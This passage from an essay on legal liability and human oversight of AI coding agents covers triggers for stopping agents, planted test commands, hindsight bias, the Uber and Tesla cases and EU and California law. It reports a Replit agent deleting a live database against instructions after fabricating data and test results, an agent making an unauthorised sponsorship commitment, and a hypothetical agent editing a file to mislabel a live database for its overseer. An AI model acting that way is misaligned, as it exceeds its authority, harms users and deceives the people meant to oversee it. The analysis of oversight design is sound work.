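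In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database despite repeated instructions restricting changes. It had earlier made up data and test results. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) use the case in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* to argue that a supervisor should treat early errors as warnings.

Yan and colleagues also tested whether past errors help predict later ones. Their model gives errors a background rate, raises the rate after each error and lets the increase fade with time. They tested it on two datasets, one of 163 recorded sessions by coding agents and one of 950 test runs in which agents made 9,017 decisions and failed at 270 of them. In both, the model predicted errors in data not used to fit it better than a similar model that left out past errors. They call the results exploratory, partly because the labels in the first dataset are provisional. An early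 error may also be a sign that the task is difficult, in which case stopping the agent would not make the next attempt safer.

Even so, stopping to find out what went wrong can be worthwhile. On the earlier figures, a held action still carries about $11 of expected harm after the automated check and a careful look by the engineer. If an error doubled the expected harm of the next six held actions, it would add $66. Ten minutes of investigation costs $15, so it pays for itself if it removes about a quarter of the added harm.

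The engineer should not have to diagnose the problem before stopping the agent. The NRC's guide separates actions that workers take as soon as they know there is a fire from actions that first require them to work out what has failed. Stopping an agent is the first kind, so the written duty lists specific triggers instead of a general instruction to use good judgement. It also requires the engineer to restart from a new plan, because the developer who could not get an agent back on track had to rewrite the instructions and begin again. The employer must ensure beforehand that the agent can stop at any point without leaving a database half changed.

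The engineer's ordinary work would not show whether the checks are effective. Of about 1,500 held actions a year, 7.5 are dangerous, and the automated check stops most of those, leaving fewer than one for the engineer to catch. If the employer plants three test commands a week, it gets 150 results a year. If the engineer caught 60% of them, the true catch rate would probably be between 52% and 68%.

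The planted commands should also raise the engineer's catch rate, because the engineer will see dangerous-looking actions more often. Without them, about 1 in 1,800 of the held actions that pass the automated check is dangerous. With them, about 1 in 11 is either dangerous or a copy of something dangerous. Under the formula used earlier, this change raises the catch rate from about 0.05% to 35% for an overseer who treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Real engineers would not follow the formula exactly, but the field experiment with medical images found an effect in the same direction.

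The copies must resemble commands that could get past the automated check, or the employer will learn only that its engineer can spot obvious dangers. They must also look like the agent's ordinary requests, because an engineer who learns to recognise planted commands will pass the test without reading anything else. The employer should record needless refusals as well as the catch rate.

The employer also needs to decide in advance what counts as failure. It could act if the engineer catches fewer than 25 of the first 50 planted commands, a test that takes about four months. An engineer whose true catch rate is 60% would do that badly only about 6% of the time. The employer should first change the arrangement, as the NRC recommends when a crew fails a drill. It could improve the display, reduce the load or take away the agent's power to delete live data. If engineers expect punishment for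 a poor result, they will have a reason to refuse any doubtful command, and the results will be a worse measure of how well they can recognise danger.

Six careful checks a day cost $9 of the engineer's time. Adding ten minutes a day to read plans, ten minutes a week to investigate a stopped agent, and the planted commands brings the total to about $28 a day, compared with $180 for checking all 120 prompts. On the earlier figures, the six checks prevent about $99 of expected harm a day. At the lower catch rate of 21%, they prevent about $35, which is still more than the $28 total.

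## Judging the overseer after the harm is done

By the time a court considers the 80th prompt, the engineer may barely remember approving it, and everyone in the room will know that the approved action deleted a customer's database. The court has to work out from records what the engineer could see and do at the time, then judge the approval without letting the outcome settle the question.

### Reconstructing what the overseer saw

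One of the most thorough reconstructions of an overseer's conduct followed a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Uber employed her to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) compared Vasquez's statements with several independent records. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she was using the car's tablet just before the crash. But an in-car camera had filmed her putting a phone at the bottom of the centre console, and the tablet's log showed she had not touched it for 19 minutes. A streaming company's records showed a television programme had been playing on her account for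 the whole trip.

Each record had gaps. The camera filmed Vasquez looking down, but its footage did not show the phone. The streaming records showed that the programme was playing but not whether she was watching it. Her lawyers later said that it was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

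An investigator looking into the deleted database would need a similar mix of records:

| Question | Record that helps answer it | What the record can't show |
|---|---|---|
| What was on the screen? | A saved copy of the prompt as the engineer saw it | Whether the engineer looked at it |
| For how long? | The times when the prompt appeared and the engineer answered | Whether the engineer was reading |
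| After how many prompts? | The day's approvals, breaks and alerts from other agents | How tired the engineer was |
| Was there an earlier warning? | The agent's plan and full action log | Whether a careful person would have understood it |
| When did the harm become final? | The database provider's log | Whether a phone call would have got through in time |
| What training did the engineer have? | Dated course materials, test results and practice drills | How much the engineer remembered |
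| What could the engineer stop? | Permission settings, written instructions and messages from managers | Pressure that nobody wrote down |

A list of the agent's commands is a poor substitute for a copy of the prompt the overseer saw, because the prompt may have shortened a command or left out which database it would affect.

Response times are better evidence that someone did not read a prompt than that they did. Adults read about four words a second, so an engineer who approved a 60-word prompt after 5 seconds cannot have read it properly. If the engineer took a minute, they may have read it three times, or they may have spent most of that time answering a colleague's message.

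Small differences between clocks matter when a case depends on a few seconds. If the employer's clock runs 3 seconds ahead of the database provider's, the second engineer's 4 seconds could appear in the records as 1 second or 7, depending on which event each clock recorded. In Tempe, the NTSB checked Uber's data against the car manufacturer's recording devices and found that they agreed.

The log also has to record who gave each command. In another investigation, the NTSB found that a Tesla driver who crashed into a house in Texas had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode the car's Autopilot (Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). An engineer and an agent often work through the same account, so if the log records only the account's name, a court might not be able to tell which of them deleted the database.

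The employer usually holds most of these records and may itself be a defendant. It should copy them on the day of the incident, before any routine deletion, and include the engineer's approvals from ordinary days for comparison.

### Hindsight bias

Even with complete records, people tend to see an event as more predictable once they know it happened. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. It is a particular problem in negligence cases, because the court has to estimate how likely the harm seemed beforehand.

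*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) tested the effect on 76 Stanford students. Each student listened to a 30-minute recording with slides about a new drawbridge in Duluth. The city did not need a bridge operator in winter, but ice or debris could get stuck under the bridge and cause a flood, which an operator could prevent by raising the bridge. An operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cause $1 million of damage, so under the Hand formula the city should hire an operator if the annual chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

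One group of students heard the evidence at a planning meeting and decided whether to hire the operator. A second group heard almost the same evidence at a trial, after the city had hired no one, a barge had lodged under the bridge, and a flood had damaged a bakery. This group had to decide whether the city was liable, using only what the city could have known when it decided not to hire.

The evidence left room for disagreement. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years, though never as high as the new bridge. One dock inspector had seen no boats break loose in ten winters, while a retired inspector remembered four or five cases in 40 years.

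At the planning meeting, 6 of 25 students (24%) would have hired the operator. At the trial, 15 of 26 (57.7%) found the city liable for not hiring one. Most of the students at the trial therefore faulted a decision that three quarters of the students at the meeting would have made. The groups were small, so the true gap between the two percentages could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 59 percentage points.

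A third group heard the trial with extra instructions from the judge, who warned them about hindsight and asked them to think of all the ways events might have turned out differently. The instructions made almost no difference, as 14 of 25 (56%) still found the city liable.

Unlike jurors in a real trial, the students decided alone, and nobody told them that the plaintiff had to prove the case. Kamin and Rachlinski also acknowledge that a trial may encourage people to look for someone to blame in a way that a planning meeting doesn't, but defendants would still face that tendency at trial. Earlier studies had also found hindsight bias in surgeons and other doctors, so expertise doesn't seem to remove it.

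### What reduces the bias

Asking people to try harder, paying them for unbiased answers, or warning them about the bias doesn't help. Kamin and Rachlinski report that earlier researchers had more success when they made people give reasons why something else might have happened. They suggest a detailed verdict form that requires jurors to write down such alternatives. Another proposal is to split the trial so that jurors judge the precautions before they learn about the accident, but it would be hard to hide from a jury that something had gone wrong.

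An employer investigating a permission prompt can hide the outcome much more easily. It could mix the 80th prompt into the ordinary work of 20 engineers with similar training, on a system where the command would do nothing, without telling them that anything was unusual. These engineers should have a reasonable workload. If 18 of them refused the prompt, the engineer who originally approved it would need to explain why. If only six refused, the original approval would be weak evidence of carelessness.

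Figures from before the accident also help. The students had to estimate the chance of a flood from conflicting testimony, but an employer can count the dangerous prompts its agent issued in the previous year. If the engineer could expect seven or eight a year, one appearing on a particular afternoon is no reason to think the risk was higher than it seemed.

The outcome is not always irrelevant. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, criticises courts for failing to consider systematically when a bad result says something about the quality of a decision. Suppose the engineer gives 90% of prompts a careful check, which catches 60% of the dangerous ones, and glances at the rest, which catches 15%. If no record shows how the engineer handled the 80th prompt, there is a 10% chance that it got only a glance. Learning that the engineer approved a dangerous command raises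 that chance to about 19%:

(0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.40) ≈ 0.19

The loss is therefore some evidence that the overseer only glanced, but it is still about four times as likely that they checked carefully and missed the problem. A court that treats the loss as proof of carelessness greatly overstates the evidence.

### The Tempe crash and criminal law

The NTSB's timeline for Tempe shows what Vasquez and the car were doing in the last few seconds:

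| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looked down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detected Herzberg but classified her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car came out of a curve, and she was within an attentive driver's normal view |
| 1.2 | The software recognised an emergency but held back from braking for a second, without alerting Vasquez |
| About 1 | Vasquez looked up |
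| 0.2 | An alert sounded as the software planned to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez began to steer |

*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in that situation. Nobody could have done much in the second after Vasquez looked up, but the time to respond began when a careful operator would have seen Herzberg. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and start to respond.

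That is enough time for many people but perhaps not for everyone. To stop completely, a driver had to brake hard within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve, and average responses in the takeover studies ranged from about 1 second to almost 3. But slowing down might have been enough. Volvo simulated the crash with its own emergency brakes, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. In 17 of 20 versions, braking that began 1.4 seconds before impact avoided Herzberg, because the slower car gave her time to get clear. The NTSB therefore seems right that an attentive operator would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

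Vasquez also had the training to meet the standard. Uber had taught its operators to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks and to keep their hands near the wheel and one foot over the brake. She had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. Watching the road would have added nothing to her duties, since Uber was paying her to do it.

It is difficult to watch the road for hours while a car drives itself, and the NTSB called humans "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. That would be a good defense for an operator who looked away once, but Vasquez was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

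Uber had made such behaviour more dangerous and less likely to be caught. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. The company also knew that operators used their phones, because it had caught 18 of them in the previous year.

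The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight of its operators as a contributing factor. The NTSB does not assign legal fault, so neither is a finding of negligence, and federal law bars the use of its accident reports in lawsuits for damages.

Prosecutors treated the company and its employee very differently. Polk (2019), the prosecutor of a neighbouring county, wrote to the county where the crash happened that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but gave no reasons. She also warned that the video of the collision probably did not show accurately what had happened, and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen". This advice was sound, because Herzberg appears in the video only about 2 seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the road at night found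 it much better lit than the recording suggested.

In 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee.

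Because of the plea, no jury decided what a careful operator would have caught. A conviction for negligent homicide would also have required a gross departure from what a reasonable person would do, not just ordinary carelessness. Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019), so no civil court decided whether the company had been negligent either. Tempe is therefore a doubtful precedent on the standard of care for overseers.

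### The Autopilot cases and civil law

A civil jury divided the blame for an April 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, between the driver and the manufacturer. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked car, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

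Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The judgment required Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages and more than $42 million in compensation. The compensation figure implies that the jury put the total loss at roughly $130 million.

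The jury evidently expected McGee to watch the road and stop, and all three tests support that. Autopilot could steer and control the car's speed, but the driver had to supervise it constantly. Any licensed driver knows what a stop sign means. McGee could easily have left the phone on the floor until the car had stopped.

He was short of time only because he looked away. With the reaction time and braking rate used earlier for Pennsylvania's speed rule, a car travelling at 62 miles an hour needs just under 100 metres to stop, and at that speed it covers the distance in about 3.5 seconds. A driver who is still searching the floor when the junction is that close can no longer stop before reaching it.

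McGee's 67% share of responsibility is still hard to apply to other overseers. He had settled a separate case with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant, so he had no share of the verdict to contest, while Tesla had a strong incentive to blame him. The percentage also describes responsibility for one crash, not the proportion of such crashes that careful drivers would prevent.

The case against Tesla was about a defective product rather than a careless overseer. According to Marquette University Law School, the plaintiffs mainly argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and done more to keep drivers attentive. An agent's developer could face similar arguments if its product lets people use the agent on live databases that the agent cannot handle safely, or if it accepts hundreds of approvals given too quickly for anyone to have read the requests.

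Tesla's supporters think hindsight influenced the verdict. *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three trade associations filed on Tesla's side, points out that McGee was overriding the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, and says that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It also notes that Florida law judges a product by what manufacturers knew when they made it, and argues that features such as camera-based driver monitoring were not yet common.

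This argument is partly strong, because pressing the accelerator makes it less certain that a better Autopilot would have saved anyone. But common practice does not always excuse a missing precaution, as *The T.J. Hooper* showed for radios. In 2017, after investigating an earlier fatal Autopilot crash in Florida, the NTSB also recommended that makers of such systems find better ways to detect whether drivers were paying attention. A document like that is one of the best answers to a charge of hindsight, because it was written before the Key Largo crash.

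In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict and said the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal (2026)). Tesla's appeal, which was still pending in August, is mainly about what the company owed the public, so a win for Tesla would not mean that McGee had been careful.

If McGee himself had sued Tesla, he would probably have received nothing, because in most American states a plaintiff who bears most of the blame cannot recover compensation. An engineer whose own business lost its data could face the same rule in a claim against the agent's developer, even if a jury thought the developer was one third to blame. The rule would not block a claim by a customer who had done nothing wrong.

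Tesla also won the first trial over a death blamed on Autopilot, in which the jury found that the technology was not at fault (Nayak, 2023, *Tesla convinces jury its Autopilot wasn't at fault in first lawsuit*). That verdict did not establish how careful the driver was.

Many other cases never reach a verdict. In September 2026 Tesla settled a claim over a California crash in which a Model S with Autopilot on hit a fire engine at about 70 miles an hour. The crash killed the driver, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, and seriously injured his brother. The terms are secret, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). Companies can settle to avoid the cost of a trial or bad publicity, so the settlement does not establish what Tesla or the driver should have done.

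In an earlier ruling in the Mendoza case, in May 2025, the judge called the name "Autopilot" misleading and let the plaintiffs pursue their claim that Tesla had misrepresented what the system could do. The ruling came before any trial of the facts, but it bears on the standard of care because a careful person relies to some extent on what the manufacturer says. If a developer advertises that its agent never needs watching, an ordinary user has a better excuse than a trained engineer for believing the claim and not watching it.

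### Discipline at work and in the professions

An employer or a court can also discipline someone for a poor check that did no harm. This largely avoids hindsight bias, because there may be no disaster to look back on. Before the Tempe crash, Uber treated phone use while operating a car as a critical breach of its rules. It fired nine of the 18 operators it caught and retrained the other nine. Their phone use was probably no safer than Vasquez's, but they faced much milder consequences than a criminal conviction.

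Lawyers face discipline of this kind when they file documents that cite court decisions an AI system has invented. The best-known American case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's injury suit against an airline. One of the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research, and another signed the resulting brief without checking the decisions it cited, several of which did not exist. A federal judge in New York fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

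The judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but lawyers remain responsible for the accuracy of what they file. He also found that these lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because they kept standing by the decisions after the airline's lawyers said they could not find them. The ruling therefore concerns professional misconduct rather than negligence, which would have required someone to prove a loss.

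Looking up the cited decisions is still the clearest example of a check that an overseer should have made. Lawyers learn to do this as a basic part of their training, and these lawyers had days to do it, when each search would have taken a few minutes. A search for a decision that doesn't exist comes back empty, so this check catches nearly every invented decision, unlike the engineer's careful look at a prompt. It works less well on a real decision that the AI system has described wrongly, since the lawyer then has to read and understand the decision.

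Engineers sometimes have an equally easy and reliable check. If a single command shows whether a database is live, an engineer who approves its deletion without running that command has little excuse.

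## Assigning responsibility for what no overseer could catch

Most dangerous actions by an AI agent are harder to check than an invented court decision. Suppose the engineer's employer runs an automated check on every action, and the engineer also carefully reviews the six riskiest each day. On the earlier figures, a customer would still lose a database about once every three years, at an average cost of $16,500 a year. If the engineer caught only 21% of what the automated check missed, the average cost would be about $33,000 a year.

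Losses like these can happen without anyone being careless. In other cases the fault lies with someone other than the overseer, such as a manager who gave the overseer too much to watch.

### How the nearest person gets the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who protects an automated system by absorbing the blame when it fails, even though that person had little control over it.

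One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level and had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water, so they shut off the backup pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. But managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage started the accident, and they had kept the reactor running.

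Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the public focused on them and overlooked the people who designed the control room and ran the plant. An overseer can therefore be partly at fault and still take far too much of the blame.

The Tempe crash is a mixed example for this reason. Htin treats the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, as a "liability sponge" who absorbed the blame for Uber's design. Uber did escape criminal charges, but an attentive operator would probably have had time to brake. The engineer with 4 seconds to stop a deletion fits Elish's idea much better.

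Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, think it can be fair to hold a person responsible if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. The engineer watching the live log has a stop button but no time to use it. The employee told only to click "approve" may have enough time but doesn't know what the prompt means.

### Regulating the person and the machine together

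Lawmakers who worry about an algorithm's mistakes often require a human to supervise it. This may create new problems, such as a person who trusts the machine too much. Crootof and colleagues use the term "MABA-MABA trap" for the mistake of assuming that a person and a machine working together will have the strengths of both. The name comes from old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

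Adding a human reviewer can help a great deal and still not be enough. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages, with no human involved. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong. When a human reviewer took part, 44% were still wrong.

Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to say what the person is there to do, and then to regulate the technology, the training and the organisation to suit that role. The person must be able to change the result if the role is to correct errors, but only has to be present if the role is just to take the blame.

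American railway rules come close to what they have in mind. Designers of automatic train controls have to give the operator adequate warning before the operator must act. Companies also have to record their assumptions about human performance so that they can later compare them with what happens in service.

This kind of regulation takes a lot of work. The US nuclear regulator's guidelines on the design of control rooms and other interfaces run to 563 pages, and Crootof and colleagues accept that such effort may be harder to justify where failures don't kill people. A software company can't do all of that for a coding agent, but it can write down its assumptions and test them, which takes very little work.

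### When the deployer should pay

A deployer can be negligent in its own right if it assigns an overseer who can't understand the prompts, fails to train that person, or runs the agent too fast for them to follow. It may also have to pay for its employee's negligence even if its own arrangements were sensible.

Because an employer is liable for its staff, a customer can recover the same money by blaming the engineer who approved a bad prompt or by blaming the employer for setting an unreasonable workload. Blaming the engineer is easier because a single log entry may be enough to prove the approval, while proving that the workload was unreasonable takes internal records and probably an expert. Civil law can therefore protect overseers from paying damages while still harming their careers.

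Passi and Singh recommend that deployers decide in advance who may stop an agent, withdraw its access or demand that it redo its work. Overseers should have dedicated time and training, or the job becomes an informal addition to a full workload. Deployers should also make access to the developer's logs a condition of adopting the agent. Without those logs, a deployer may be unable to show that the product failed, and its own engineer becomes the easiest person to blame.

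Htin proposes three duties. Under the first, a deployer would be negligent if it put a person in charge of a high-risk system without designing the work around human abilities. Htin suggests using an existing framework, such as a list of 36 questions from the nonprofit Partnership on AI. The deployer would also have to train overseers for both the system's normal operation and its failures, and sometimes slow them down on purpose. For example, a judge might have to write down reasons for a sentence before seeing an algorithm's risk score, and an engineer might have to name the database that a command will change before reading the agent's description of the command.

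A deployer could answer all 36 questions and still have an overseer who catches nothing. The list helps in designing the overseer's work, but the results of planted test commands would be better evidence that the design succeeded.

Courts could also treat the agent somewhat like an employee. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) asks when the agent departed from the task its user had authorised. In one case, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had authorised it to seek access but not to make that commitment.

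Yao compares an agent that drifts away from anything its user approved to an employee who abandons the job to pursue private business. Employers usually don't have to pay for harm done that way, so Yao would place responsibility on the developer under product liability. The comparison could excuse deployers too easily, since a victim can sue the employee but not the agent. A company that chose to give its agent the power to delete live data should also answer for that choice, even if nobody told the agent to use the power.

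### When the developer should pay

A developer may be negligent if it could reasonably have built an agent that was safer or easier to oversee. Passi and Singh suggest, for instance, letting users click on part of an agent's output to see the steps that produced it. Under product liability, the victim has to show that the product was defective, but often doesn't have to show that the developer was careless.

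An agent that sometimes makes mistakes isn't necessarily defective. In the engineer's case, a better argument for a defect is that the product carried out deletions immediately and gave customers no way to hold them. The developer can often fix such a problem more cheaply than its customers can. If building a hold costs the developer $500,000, and each of 1,000 customers would otherwise spend $5,000 on its own version, building it once saves $4.5 million overall.

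Htin's second duty would require developers to show that their systems are technically robust. If nobody could explain a harm, a court would presume that the developer was negligent unless the developer proved it had followed a recognised standard, such as the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency. This would help victims who can't see inside the system. But it might protect a developer that documented its compliance and still sold an agent nobody could stop in time. The victim should be able to counter proof of compliance by pointing to an obvious missing safeguard.

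The third duty would require developers and deployers to monitor systems after release and report serious failures to a central database, and developers would also have to fix known problems. Once a type of failure was in the database, nobody could plead ignorance of it. Even now, a developer that lets agents delete a database and its backups without confirmation has a weak claim to be surprised when one does, given the publicity about PocketOS.

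### Paying without fault

Strict liability is attractive mainly because it covers the $16,500 a year in losses left over in the engineer's case. It also affects whether a company uses the agent at all. Suppose the agent earns the engineer's employer an extra $10,000 a year. Under negligence law, a careful employer keeps the $10,000 and its customers bear the $16,500. Under strict liability, the employer pays the $16,500 itself, so it loses money on the agent until it finds a safer method.

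Htin prefers negligence, arguing that strict liability for unforeseeable risks would burden innovation and could cripple open-source development. Strict liability also suits a product that stays the same better than an AI system that changes after release. These concerns are reasonable for a developer that gives its software away and cannot know how people will use it, but they are much weaker for the engineer's employer, which can count its agent's dangerous actions and include the expected losses in its prices.

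Making one party pay also affects how much care the others take. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) model an expert, such as a doctor, who can consult an AI system before choosing between a safe option and a risky one. The expert can pay to check the system's recommendation, but a check finds only some errors. The developer can pay to make the system more accurate, but nobody else can observe how much it invests.

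If the expert is liable for harm to others, the expert checks whenever checking is worthwhile. But the developer has no reason to improve the system, because it doesn't pay for mistakes and can't charge more for accuracy that customers can't see. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but an expert with little reputation at stake follows a favourable recommendation without checking. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making the expert liable can be better only if it leads the expert to check.

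With their illustrative figures, a liable expert checks favourable recommendations when the system is reliable between about 14% and 89% of the time. Below that range the expert takes the safe option anyway, and above it a check costs more than it saves. Making the operator of a very reliable system liable therefore produces neither checking nor investment, and it is better to make the developer pay.

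The "operator" in this model decides whether to use the system and how carefully to monitor it. In the running case, the operator is mostly the employer. Holding the engineer liable for a 4-second deletion can't produce useful monitoring, because no amount of attention would be enough, but holding the employer liable might, because the employer can slow the agent down.

De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the operator liable unless they checked the output. This rule leads to too much checking because operators may check only to shift liability to the developer. A court would also need proof that the check took place, and an engineer could easily satisfy such a rule by leaving every prompt open for a minute.

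Shared liability gives both sides some reason to take care, but less than each would have if it were fully liable. In the model, making the operator liable would work better than sharing liability if everyone could observe the system's accuracy, because customers would then pay more for a safer product and both sides would have the right incentives. Htin's failure database would therefore strengthen the case for making deployers liable.

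A developer can also accept liability by contract. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers against copyright lawsuits over its AI's output. De Chiara and colleagues think this kind of promise can commit a developer to improving its product, because it will have to pay if it doesn't.

### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

As Bauer (2026) summarises it in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority. Crootof and colleagues had criticised the 2021 draft for placing no duty on deployers to train overseers, so the final law addresses part of their criticism.

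These duties do not yet apply to most of the systems they were written for. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review (2026), the regulation moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, education and credit decisions, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Bauer gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

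The EU's requirements for high-risk AI may never apply to the engineer's coding agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies agents that screen job applicants as high-risk, but does not classify coding agents that way. That could change if a coding agent took on a high-risk function. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specific to agents.

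Where Article 14 does apply, readings differ on whether it requires a capable overseer or only a present one. Htin argues that such laws require a human to be there without making sure the human can do the job. Bauer reads Article 14 as requiring someone who can actually override the system. Similarly, under the European Commission's draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, adding a person does not remove a system from that category if the person can't in fact overturn its output.

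Bauer's reading of the text is better, because everything on the list is something the overseer must be able to do. An engineer with 4 seconds cannot override a deletion, so a high-risk system that worked that way would fail Article 14 however many people watched it. The fault would begin with the system's design, since Article 14 is about how providers build these systems.

Htin is still right about what may happen in practice. A regulator can easily confirm that a company appointed an overseer and gave them a training course, but not that the overseer would notice a mistake. Knowing about automation bias doesn't prevent it. Bauer cites a trial in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Article 14 sets no minimum rate for catching errors, so regulators who want to enforce more than an overseer's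 presence will need evidence such as results from tests with planted errors.

### Compensation in Europe and California

Someone who loses data also needs a way to claim compensation. In February 2025, the European Commission dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made claims involving AI easier to prove. But the revised Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must put into national law by 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software and AI systems. If technical complexity makes the victim's case excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

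The directive would not help the customer in the running case. It compensates individuals, and covers lost data only if the data were not for professional use. A family might have a claim if an agent erased its photographs, but a business that lost its customer records would have to rely on its contract or ordinary negligence law. The new rules also apply only to products that go on the market after the December deadline.

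A California law, AB 316, in effect since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves merely by saying that the system acted autonomously. Under this law, the engineer's employer could not escape liability by saying that the agent chose to delete the database, but it could still argue that it took reasonable care. The engineer could still argue that no person could have reacted in 4 seconds, because that argument is about human ability, not the agent's autonomy.

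Yao notes that AB 316 does not settle how to divide responsibility between users and developers. Another California law, SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but it targets much larger dangers than a lost database. Htin also cites a proposal, SB 833, that would require human approval before AI systems act in critical infrastructure. Such a rule would need to specify how much time the human must have, or it could create more overseers who take the blame for harm they cannot prevent.

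### Dividing the fault for the deleted database

Suppose first that the employer held risky actions for review, limited the engineer to six an hour and ran an automated check. One held action carries a clear warning that it will delete a live database with no separate backup. The engineer approves it after three seconds. The engineer is at fault, since the limit left plenty of time to read the warning. The employer still has to compensate the customer for its employee's mistake.

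Now suppose the prompt described the live database as a test copy, because the developer's software took the description from a file that the agent had edited. The engineer spent a minute on the prompt and had no reason to doubt it. The engineer is not at fault, and the employer probably isn't either unless its tests had already exposed the problem. The developer should pay, because its software let the agent change the description that the engineer relied on.

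The blame falls differently if the employer did not hold risky actions. In one version, it left the automated check off and sent the engineer 120 prompts a day in a single stream, and the 80th plainly described the deletion. The engineer should have noticed it but had already answered 79 others. The employer deserves most of the blame because it could have prevented the loss by switching on the automated check or separating the few dangerous prompts from the rest.

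In the other version, the deletion appeared in a live log and became final 4 seconds later, with no earlier sign of trouble. The engineer deserves none of the blame. The employer is to blame for choosing an arrangement that could not work. The developer shares the blame if its product offered no way to delay deletions, but not if the employer switched off a delay feature.

| What happened | Engineer | Employer | Developer |
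|---|---|---|---|
| Held for review, plain warning, approved at a glance | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Held for review, developer's display was wrong | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Not held separately, 80th of 120 prompts | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| Not held, 4 seconds in a live log, no delay available | 0% | 70% | 30% |

These percentages are judgements, and the learner-driver cases show how widely judges can differ on such figures. In the third row, the employer would owe the customer the full $50,000, because it pays the engineer's share as well as its own. In the last row, the employer would owe $35,000 and the developer $15,000.

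Some losses fit none of these rows. The automated check may have worked as well as anyone could expect, the display may have been accurate, and a careful engineer may still have missed the danger. Under negligence law, the customer then bears the loss unless a contract provides otherwise.

It would be fairer for the employer to accept these losses in its contracts, because it profits from the agent and decides how to use it. Spread across 100 customers, $16,500 a year comes to $165 each. Bauer notes that exclusions for generative AI appeared in January 2026, so the employer's insurance may not cover the cost.

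### Would overseers stop paying attention?

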